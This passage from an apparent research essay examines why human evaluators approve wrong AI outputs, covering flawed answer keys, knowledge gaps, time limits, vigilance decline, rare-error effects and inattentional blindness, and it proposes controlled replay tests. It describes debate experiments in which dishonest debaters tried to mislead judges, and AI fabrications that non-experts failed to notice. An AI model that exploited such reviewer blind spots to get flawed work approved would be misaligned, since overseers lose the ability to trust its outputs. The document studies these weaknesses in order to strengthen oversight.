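The auditors looked only at problems the model struggled with, so the flawed ones they found make up about 16% of the whole set. Suppose researchers used an answer key like this to score human evaluators, and 16 of every 100 programs that failed the tests actually worked. An evaluator who made no mistakes would approve those 16, and the researchers would record a false-approval rate of 16%. Extra time, knowledge or intelligence could not reduce that rate, so it would look like a human limit that no remedy can overcome.

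An answer key can also be too lenient. OpenAI had advised developers to switch to a different set, SWE-Bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice after a further audit estimated that about 30% of the set's tasks were broken. Some of the tests checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. An evaluator who approves one of those solutions has made a false approval, but the key counts it as correct. Reviewers also don't fully agree on which tasks are broken. Human engineers identified 249, while a process that combined AI agents with a researcher's final judgment found 200.

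Researchers can reduce this problem by having experts recheck the cases where the evaluators disagree with the key, plus a sample of the cases where they agree. If the experts recheck only the disagreements, they will find good outputs wrongly marked bad in the key but miss bad outputs marked good both in the key and by the evaluators.

### When the better evaluators are different people

A developer who wants to know whether enhancement would help might compare its more capable evaluators with its less capable ones. One highly capable evaluator may have been the participant whom Bowman and colleagues excluded from their QuALITY results. Without any help, this person scored 89% in five minutes, not far below the published figure for people with no time limit. The researchers suspected a talent for speed-reading but couldn't completely rule out cheating. This result alone doesn't establish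 that faster minds would fix most of the errors on this task.

Someone who reads very fast may also have a better memory, more practice with exams or a stronger wish to do well. Giving ordinary readers more time is a safer test than comparing them with fast readers, because everything else about them stays the same. Researchers can assign time limits at random, but not intelligence. In Recchia's experiment, for example, participants who scored higher on a numeracy test were somewhat more accurate, but this doesn't show that improving a person's numeracy would improve their verdicts.

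The comparison can also make enhancement look less useful than it would be. If every evaluator falls short of what a problem requires, the best will do no better than the worst, even though a much larger increase in ability might solve the problem. Researchers can supply part of what greater ability would have produced. If evaluators can't see what follows from a set of facts, researchers can work out the missing step and show it to them. If the evaluators then spot the error, their reasoning was probably the obstacle.

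### The replay test

A *replay test* combines these precautions. The developer collects outputs that evaluators approved but that turned out to be wrong. New evaluators then judge the same outputs with one condition changed at a time, and the developer sees which changes help them catch the errors.

Three groups of evaluators could judge the chatbot reply that recommended aspirin for a child with a fever. One group might have twice the usual time. Another might have the usual time and a reference sheet that includes the warning about Reye's syndrome. A third might read the same advice rewritten in flat, hesitant prose, which would help show whether the warm, confident style had persuaded people.

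A developer can easily change two things at once by accident. If the reference sheet contains only the warning about aspirin, it also draws evaluators' attention to aspirin, and the developer can't tell whether they missed the error without the sheet because they lacked knowledge or because their attention lapsed. The sheet should therefore cover the other drugs in the reply too. Evaluators given more time may use the extra time to look up facts they didn't know, so to test the effect of time alone, the developer has to give them exactly the same sources as everyone else.

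Each batch also needs right answers mixed in with the wrong ones, to show whether a change has improved people's judgment or only made them stricter.

One group has to judge the outputs again with nothing changed. Without this control, almost any change will look like a remedy, because the developer chose the outputs for having fooled somebody, and some did so by luck. For instance, if a wrong answer fools 60% of evaluators, 40% of new ones will catch it even if nothing changes. The effect of a change is therefore the control group's false-approval rate minus the rate in the group with the change. New evaluators may also be more careful because they know they are in a study, but assigning them to groups at random makes this equally likely in each.

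Apparent catches can have nothing to do with better judgment. In Recchia's experiment, people reached the right answer in 72 cases where the model's direct answer had been wrong, and Recchia and colleagues read the conversations to find out why. In 20 of them, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. Four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and six had learned nothing useful from the model. The person had drawn out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from what the model told them in only 40 cases. Replaying a fixed text stops the model from changing its answer, but people can still make slips and lucky guesses, and the control group shows how often they do.

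The control group's verdicts also help distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If most of its members catch a mistake that the first evaluator missed, the developer may need only a second opinion. If nearly all of them approve it too, more votes won't help, and the developer has reason to find out which change does.

Sometimes any of several changes would catch the same error. Evaluators who have never heard of Reye's syndrome might reject the aspirin reply if they have either the reference sheet or an extra half hour and a medical library. The error then has no single cause, and the developer can pick the cheaper remedy. In other cases neither change works alone, because evaluators need both the fact and the time to apply it. To detect this, the developer needs a group that gets both changes. Recchia and colleagues used this kind of design when they combined the two arguments with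 the offer of a bonus payment, so that some participants got both, some got one and some got neither. The bonus made no measurable difference.

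## Checking whether the evaluator lacked knowledge

If evaluators approved a wrong answer because they lacked a fact, new evaluators who are given that fact should catch the error far more often, and so should experts in the subject. Extra effort should barely help. For example, an evaluator who doesn't know that aspirin is dangerous for children with a fever won't learn this by carefully rereading a reply that recommends it.

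A fact sheet changes only what the evaluator knows, while bringing in an expert also adds practice with similar problems and a sense of where mistakes are easy to miss. If an expert catches an error that people with the fact sheet still miss, those people probably needed training in the subject rather than another fact.

### Able people outside their field

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, shows that effort achieves little without the right background. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions so that a web search would not give away the answers. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026), skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question and got 34% right, while people who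 had a PhD in the subject, or were studying for one, got 65%. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

According to the From the New World blog post *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark*, the non-experts were PhD candidates in other fields. They were used to research and could look up anything. Yet if people either know an answer or guess, their score of 34% means that they knew only 12% of the answers, compared with 53% for the experts. Half an hour online seems to have given them very little of the knowledge that specialists gained through years of study.

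The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting errors identified in retrospect. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute those errors to flawed questions, whereas From the New World says many of the experts' errors were their own mistakes on very hard questions.

GPQA doesn't show which part of an expert's background helped them answer the questions. From the New World argues that the questions mainly test knowledge retrieval, but specialists have also practiced the kinds of calculation their field requires. The question writers tried to write questions that people couldn't answer by searching the web, so non-experts would probably do better on everyday questions in the same subjects.

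GPQA also did not test evaluation directly, because participants had to find an answer rather than judge one. Judging might be easier, since people can look up the specific answer proposed, or harder, since a fluent explanation of a wrong answer might persuade them to stop looking. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) observed people who took a test with help from an AI assistant. Experts mostly used the assistant as a sanity check and were more likely to recognize and ignore its fabrications, which non-experts often failed to notice. Novices relied on it when they were unsure, often pasting in the exam question almost word for word.

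AI systems have since overtaken the experts on this test. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, according to OpenAI, which puts the expert baseline at 70%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the hardest 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the company no longer runs the test on new models because the leading scores are clustered near the top. On questions like these, a specialist hired to check the model's answers would get more questions wrong than the model does.

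### Hiding a story from the judge

Researchers can create a gap in an evaluator's knowledge by withholding a text. Several teams have done this with QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories that Bowman and colleagues used in their sandwiching experiment. Each question in these teams' studies had one right and one wrong option.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some workers had only the story, others also saw short quotations from it, and a third group saw the quotations and a written argument for each answer option. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. The quotations helped even though half of them came from writers defending the wrong option, who earned a bonus five times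 larger for a successful deception than for a successful honest argument.

In a pilot study, Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds, which made almost no difference. Supplying facts helped and an extra minute did not, which fits a lack of knowledge but also a lack of time, because a story of this length takes 15 to 30 minutes to read and one more minute was unlikely to help much. With half an hour, the workers could have found the facts themselves, so either quotations or enough time could have prevented many of their errors.

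A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counterarguments and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment. Again, people who read the arguments did no better than people who saw only the story and the quotations.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) withheld the story from judges entirely. Its 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and as debaters, who could read the story. Debaters could show judges short passages, which the software certified as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with AI debaters and 21 human judges.

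| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Help given | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | None | 62–70% |
| | | Quotations | 72–74% |
| | | Quotations and arguments | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations | 75% |
| | | Quotations and arguments | 72–73% |
| Michael and colleagues | None | Human consultant | 74% |
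| | | Two human debaters | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | None | None | 60% |
| | | AI consultant | 78% |
| | | Two AI debaters | 88% |

The ranges for the first experiment reflect different ways of choosing the wrong option. In the second experiment, judges could decline to answer, and the percentages come from the version that gave them less incentive to decline.

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment started with almost no idea of the answer. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each option a probability between 45% and 55%. The debaters then showed them selected excerpts, which averaged only 3.5% of the story. These excerpts made up for most of what the judges had not read, bringing their accuracy to 84%, not far below the 92.5% that the researchers estimated was the highest achievable.

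Judges made mistakes when they saw too few of the sentences they needed. Michael and colleagues went through every wrong verdict, roughly 25 in each format, and recorded all the causes they could find. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed. Khan and colleagues found that the same two problems were the most common in their experiment. They also found that letting judges question the debaters after each round did not raise accuracy, although accuracy was already too high to improve much.

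The experiment was designed around missing information, but other causes also contributed to the judges' errors. In 38% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a mistaken intuition, and in 25%, the judge ended the debate after a single round. These figures overlap because many verdicts had several causes. They suggest that an evaluator who lacks a fact may still go wrong after receiving it, by failing to notice it or give it proper weight.

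### What a quotation cannot supply

A hidden story is a weak stand-in for missing expertise, because any educated person can understand the missing sentence as soon as they see it. Michael and colleagues call this a "limited notion of expertise gap". Professional knowledge also includes knowing what a statement means, when it applies and what else should be there.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One problem required the agent to adapt a published calculation from five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. Two of the weaker agents used formulas from the published paper without making the necessary changes. If a layperson judging this work received a certified quotation from the paper, the quoted formula would match the agent's exactly, and the layperson would have good reason to approve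 a wrong answer. A specialist would probably notice at once that the formula was for the wrong number of dimensions.

The story experiments also depend on certified quotations. Without them, Khan and colleagues note, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot and the judge could not detect it. They add that some of an AI model's knowledge may be hard to cite or to verify with any tool. Much human expertise is similar. An experienced doctor may find a set of symptoms odd without being able to cite a source that says so.

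Fiction also makes the judge's task easier because people don't have half-remembered facts or firm opinions about an invented spaceship, as they often do about medical or political questions. The high scores in these experiments therefore probably overestimate how well a layperson could judge expert work using citations.

### When the expert is wrong

Replacing the layperson with a specialist removes most of these difficulties, but specialists make mistakes too. World experts supplied both the problems and the answers in Chandra and colleagues' collection. A typical problem would take such an expert a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

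At first its score looked lower because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the agent's answer turned out to be right in every case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of other physics tests, also has a category for apparent AI errors that are really defects in the test, including incorrect reference solutions.

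These experts knew their field. They had presumably made a mistake somewhere in a long calculation, so more facts would not have helped them.

As models improve, an expert's disagreement with the model becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right on 98% of problems, an expert is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the model is right on 9.8% of problems (0.98 × 0.10), and only the expert is right on 1.8% (0.02 × 0.90). So when just one of them is right, it is the model about 84% of the time. A developer who treated the expert's answer as final would mostly penalize the model for correct answers when the two disagreed. It makes more sense to examine both solutions when they disagree, as Chandra and colleagues did.

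Their study also shows how scarce qualified experts are. A single AI agent attempted all 50 problems, but they doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. They estimate that experts in neighboring specialties would need considerably longer than a day for a typical problem. A developer who wants a qualified person to check each answer would need many specialists, even within one branch of physics, and the few who qualify may already have more to review than they can handle.

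### What a quicker learner would gain

More intelligent people plausibly learn faster, but they still need something to learn from. How much enhancement would help an evaluator who lacks a fact depends on where that fact can be found.

An evaluator can find some facts, such as the warning about aspirin and Reye's syndrome, with a short search. A more intelligent evaluator might suspect sooner that there was something to look up, but a checklist telling reviewers to look up every drug in a reply would have the same effect and require almost no effort.

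Other knowledge takes years to acquire, so faster learning would be more valuable. It still would not have given the non-experts in the GPQA study the knowledge they lacked. In half an hour, someone who learned ten times as fast as they did would learn about as much as they would in five hours, which is far less than a degree requires. The benefit would come over a career, because a physicist who learned a new specialty in one year instead of four could become qualified to check several kinds of work that currently need separate reviewers. Where experts already exist, hiring one is quicker and cheaper than enhancing someone and then training them. The case for enhancement is stronger when the work crosses so many specialties that no available person understands all of it.

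Faster thinking shortens only some parts of training. A student of theoretical physics learns largely from papers and calculations, and could work through them as fast as they could think. A doctor also learns by seeing how patients fare, and if a treatment takes six months to fail, thinking faster won't reveal the failure sooner. Rare conditions are slow to learn because the doctor has to wait for a case.

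Sometimes an evaluator lacks a fact because nobody knows it yet. Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome. An evaluator in 1950, however intelligent, could not have rejected the chatbot's advice on those grounds, because nobody had collected the evidence. Greater intelligence might have led someone to suspect the link and design a study sooner, but someone would still have had to carry out the study.

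The answers in Chandra and colleagues' collection were also unpublished, but both people and AI agents could derive them from known physics. An evaluator who cannot derive such an answer is limited by reasoning ability rather than missing observations, so quality enhancement could help.

### How reviewers lose what they know

Reviewers also have to maintain their knowledge. As AI takes over routine checking, they get less practice, and their skill may fade before anyone needs it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem in an organization whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working.

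The model uses d′, the measure of how well someone can tell right outputs from wrong ones. In the numerical example,

d′² = 0.25 + K + G,

where 0.25 represents what people could detect without special training, K is what practice and training add, and G is what the checker adds. When the checker fails, G falls to zero. Skill fades a little in each period, and the organization pays for practice and training to replace it.

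A better automated checker makes human skill less useful as long as the checker is working. If it already finds nearly every error, another month of training helps reviewers catch very few more, so the organization pays for less training. Gan and Gan assume that the organization foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error, so the decline does not depend on carelessness. The table shows the share of errors caught when reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good work.

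| Checker | Human skill (K) | Checker working | Checker first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (G = 2.25) | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle (G = 6.25) | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest (G = 16) | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with invented values, so they illustrate a mechanism but do not predict outcomes in any real company. The result also depends on human and machine evidence being able to substitute for each other. Some tools may instead make expertise more valuable, for instance by producing findings that only a specialist can interpret.

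Real professions show similar declines, though the cause is less certain. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors found an adenoma in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could explain part of the drop. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they landed by hand.

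Faster learning would help an organization recover. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To keep skill from falling below the required level of 1 until then, the organization has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. By the same formula, if people learned fast enough for training to work after two periods, a starting level of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, would be enough. Quicker learners would still need this smaller reserve of skill, because errors missed before the retraining takes effect will already have caused harm.

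Regular practice maintains that reserve without enhancing anyone. US rules require a nuclear reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active license, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan suggest that people who check AI should similarly do a minimum amount of checking without the machine, take regular tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fall below the minimum. If natural errors are too rare for a test, the organization can plant some.

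## Checking whether the evaluator lacked time or attention

Two reviewers who know that aspirin can be dangerous for a feverish child may still approve a reply that recommends it. One might run out of time before finishing the check, and the other might overlook the word "aspirin."

A replay test can show whether a reviewer needed more time, like the one who ran out of it, or a fresh or narrower look, like the one who missed the word. The test compares four conditions.

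| Condition | Time limit | Place in the session | Task | What a higher catch rate suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Usual | Late | Judge the whole reply | |
| More time | Doubled | Late | Judge the whole reply | The check was unfinished |
| Fresh | Usual | Early | Judge the whole reply | Earlier work had worn attention down |
| Focused | Usual | Late | Check only the drugs | Attention was spread too thin |

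The conditions overlap a little. Evaluators who check only the drugs have less to do, so the developer should shorten their time limit to match. Evaluators given extra time may reread the reply and notice a word they had missed, which would make a lapse of attention look like a lack of time.

Records of how long people took can help show whether they ran out of time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task, so the limit may well have cut their checks short. *HoT* (2025) tested a way of highlighting the key facts in an AI's answer and gave people up to two minutes to decide whether each answer was right. With highlights, they took 47 seconds on average, nearly 25% less than without, and were more likely to accept the answer. Because that average was well under the limit, most of them probably wouldn't have used extra time.

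### What extra minutes buy

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) tested how viewing time affected 50,444 people's ability to tell photographs from AI-generated images. The researchers randomly varied how long each image stayed on screen. Accuracy in spotting AI images was 77% with five seconds, 80% with ten and 82% with twenty. For real photographs, accuracy leveled off by five seconds.

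Some AI images fooled more than half of the people who saw them. Their number fell as viewing time increased, and then stopped falling.

| Viewing time | Share of AI images that fooled most viewers |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 17% |
| Unlimited | 17% |

Giving people twenty seconds instead of one removed more than half of their systematic errors, but removing the time limit didn't reduce them further. Someone who could look twice as fast would do as well in ten seconds as others do in twenty, but would still misjudge the last 17%. The researchers deliberately chose images that didn't look fake at first glance, so an ordinary collection would probably contain fewer such cases.

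Extra time keeps helping for much longer when evaluators have more to read. An increase can also be too small to help, like the extra minute that Parrish and colleagues gave people with a long story. A replay test should therefore include a group with no time limit.

A tight time limit can also make people rely more on an AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of cells in a tissue image were tumor cells. Each person judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate beside them. Half the images had a ten-second countdown.

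| Average error, in percentage points | No limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| With AI, when wrong advice overturned a correct judgment | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The last row counts an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, because a common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumor cells. Wrong advice turned a correct estimate into an incorrect one in 19 of 280 cases without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. The resulting estimates were further from the truth with the countdown, but with only 19 such cases in each condition, this difference could be partly due to chance. People also moved closer to the AI's figure with the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation.

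Evaluators who have enough time may still not check independently. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with sufficient time evaluated sources better than people in a hurry. But among those with sufficient time, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging whether sources were trustworthy, while those without one scored 44.3%. The difference is modest and appeared on only one of the three parts of the evaluation score.

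Slower evaluators may also be stricter without being more accurate. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to reject both wrong and correct advice from an AI. The experiment did not assign decision times, so people may have spent longer on cases they already doubted.

### Attention over a long session

Psychologists have studied lapses of attention since 1948, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in steps, like a clock hand, for an occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews this research. Mackworth's observers missed more double steps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes helped considerably.

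The decline over time, called the vigilance decrement, typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over half an hour of monotonous work.

Researchers still disagree about whether observers become worse at telling signals from noise (lower sensitivity, or d′), become less willing to report signals they are unsure about, or stop attending for moments at a time, as when the mind wanders. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 on a standardized scale, which is fairly large.

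Critics replied that many such losses are measurement artifacts. Observers in these experiments rarely raise false alarms, so if they become less willing to report anything, their hits fall but their false alarms can't fall much further, and the calculated d′ drops. The critics tested this by having people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. Some people also saw occasional decoys, such as animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. An analysis of only the responses to targets and decoys showed that people became less willing to respond over time, but their sensitivity held steady. Other researchers dispute how far this result extends, and a reanalysis of a large data set found evidence of lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause as an open problem.

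These experiments only partly resemble an evaluator's work, because Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, while a chatbot's reply stays on the screen. Donald Broadbent, one of the field's founders, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. The findings probably apply best to people who monitor an AI agent live and must step in before it does harm.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) quotes a programmer who was "more drained" after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after writing code for twice as long. Other programmers complained that AI had multiplied the amount of code while the number of reviewers stayed the same. Both are opinions rather than measurements. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers reported overwhelming mental load and relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.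 The study didn't vary the load, so it can't show that tiredness caused this reliance.

### Experts with too much to check

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well experts check long AI-written research reports. The experts were PhD students who had published in the fields they judged. Each chose three reports on questions they had written themselves, and the researchers picked 40 claims per report to check. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among them. They had made most of these false by altering a real sentence, for instance by reversing cause and effect. The experts knew that they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

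The experts got 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims right. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were false. Only 23 claims were true, so at most 23 of the experts' 56 mistakes were wrong rejections, and at least 33 were approvals of false claims.

The experts then went through three rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI agent checked the claims and gave its verdict and evidence. The experts, who knew the agent could be wrong, then decided whether to change their own verdicts. Each round used a stronger agent, and the experts' accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The three rounds took about a third of the experts' total time.

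Repeated checking alone doesn't explain the improvement. In the first audit, the agent was right about 40 of the experts' 56 mistakes, and the experts corrected 32 of those. It was wrong about the other 16, and they corrected none. They may not have looked at those 16 again, because the procedure sends a claim back for review when the agent disagrees with the expert. The experts also did not simply defer to the agent, since they kept their own verdict on 19 of the 23 claims that they had judged correctly and the agent had not.

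The experts may have made the original mistakes because they ran out of time before finding the right paper, since a single hard claim can take hours to check. They may also have missed something in a paper they had open. In a pilot study, the researchers noticed that people concentrated well on the first several claims and less well as the session went on, but they gave no figures. The agents supplied sources as well as a reason to look again, so the audits can't separate these explanations. A replay test could separate them by sending some mistaken verdicts back with no new evidence and others with the relevant paper attached.

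### Doubts that never reach the rating

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which experts did not need outside knowledge to find an AI judge's errors. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each rating, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points too high or too low on a five-point scale. They kept only the 26 errors that a person could verify from the video itself.

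The experts marked clear disagreement with 44% of these planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught larger errors more often.

| Size of the planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Inattention may explain some of the misses, since the experts had watched the videos and only had to compare the AI's score with what they had seen. But some of these qualities are matters of taste, and the experts' ratings agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's. An expert who accepted a two-point error may have found the score reasonable. Knowledge still mattered for errors that the researchers had not planted. One biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one commented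 that they didn't know enough to judge it.

The experts often doubted the AI's score without changing their own. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Keeping a rating could be right, because they had made it before seeing the AI's score and a false score gave them no reason to change it. But a developer who collected only the final ratings would learn little about which AI scores the experts distrusted. Asking reviewers separately how far they agree with the AI preserves that information without requiring them to judge better.

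### When errors are rare

The researchers altered more than a quarter of the scores in the EduPanel experiment. Real errors are often much rarer, and people miss a larger share of things they seldom find. In laboratory searches, that share can rise from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets become rare.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 breast scans that showed cancer and 50 that did not to the normal work of a hospital screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reread all 100 in a session where half of the scans showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work but only 12% in the later session.

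*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (by about 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average shift is probably smaller. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because its task was easy.

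This shift can look like a lack of time, but people end the search themselves. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments that tested seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

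Rare errors become a bigger problem as models improve, even for evaluators who never tire. Suppose an evaluator has a d′ of 2 and wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible. If a share w of outputs is wrong, the best policy is to reject an output when its suspicion exceeds

d′/2 + ln((1 − w)/w)/d′,

measured in standard deviations above the average for right outputs. As w falls, this threshold rises, because a suspicious output is increasingly likely to be a right one that looks odd.

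| Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 84% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 46% | 2% | 93% | 0.44 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 99% | 0.10 |

The evaluator's accuracy rises to 99% while J, the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong outputs, falls to 0.10. At that point the evaluator approves nine in ten wrong outputs, so training on these approvals does little to stop a model from repeating them. Real reviewers also shift toward approval, though usually not this far.

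At an error rate of 1%, a more able evaluator with a d′ of 3 who followed the same policy would catch about 49% of wrong outputs instead of 10%. A developer could also ask the original evaluator to keep the threshold that suits an error rate of 50%. The evaluator would then catch 84% of wrong outputs, but would also reject about 19 right ones for every wrong one caught. That many false rejections is tolerable if a rejection only sends the output to a second reviewer.

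Mackworth found that feedback kept observers alert, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made people even less willing to report rare targets. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Planting extra errors in the work may not be enough either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested inserted cases and found that they did no better than having two people read each scan.

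### Errors nobody is looking for

People also miss obvious things that they have no reason to expect. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In one experiment, people watched a video and counted how often players in white shirts passed a ball. About half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar experiments with medical staff. In the most famous one, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths, and the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla many times larger than a typical growth. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at the gorilla, so they didn't miss it for lack of time to look there.

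The gorilla had no medical importance, but another study that Hults and colleagues describe used real disease. Specialists reading brain scans in the routine way missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. This second reading is close to the focused condition of a replay test. The result suggests that much of the problem was what the routine readers were looking for, though the two radiologists may also have been more skilled or read more slowly.

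An evaluator checking a medical reply for dangerous drugs could similarly miss an invented guideline. A checklist that mentions invented sources would lead the evaluator to expect them, but no checklist covers every way a new model might fail.

More intelligent evaluators might be no more likely to notice something unexpected. People who score higher on tests of working memory, the ability to hold and use information in mind for a short time, tend to direct their attention better when they know what matters. But Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little evidence that working memory or reasoning ability predicts who notices an unexpected object. Those studies compared people within the ordinary range of ability, so they can't rule out an effect from a much larger increase.

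Sustained attention depends on more than ability. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* lists stress, motivation and a tendency to daydream among the reasons some people's performance declines faster than others'. In a study of airport baggage screeners, conscientiousness predicted how many targets they missed. A highly intelligent evaluator who finds the work tedious may do no better than others after the first half hour.

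Expertise protects against missing things only in some cases. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how the rarity of targets affected them. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They suggest that expertise involves filtering out whatever doesn't bear on the task. But experienced police officers did better than trainees at noticing a gun, which police work teaches people to watch for. In a simulated traffic stop, 33% of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees.

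Hults and colleagues propose adding reviewers with different goals, so that one reviewer looks for what another has no reason to expect. For the reply about the feverish child, one reviewer could check only the drugs while another checked only whether the cited guidelines exist.

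## Checking whether the evaluator could not follow the reasoning

An evaluator can have all the facts they need, plenty of time and a clear head, and still approve a wrong answer because they can't work out what follows from the facts. Suppose the reply about the feverish child recommends paracetamol every six hours instead of aspirin. Two paragraphs later, it suggests a cold syrup and says that this also contains paracetamol. Each medicine alone stays within the daily maximum that the reply gives, but together they exceed it. To notice this, the evaluator has to add amounts from two separate paragraphs.

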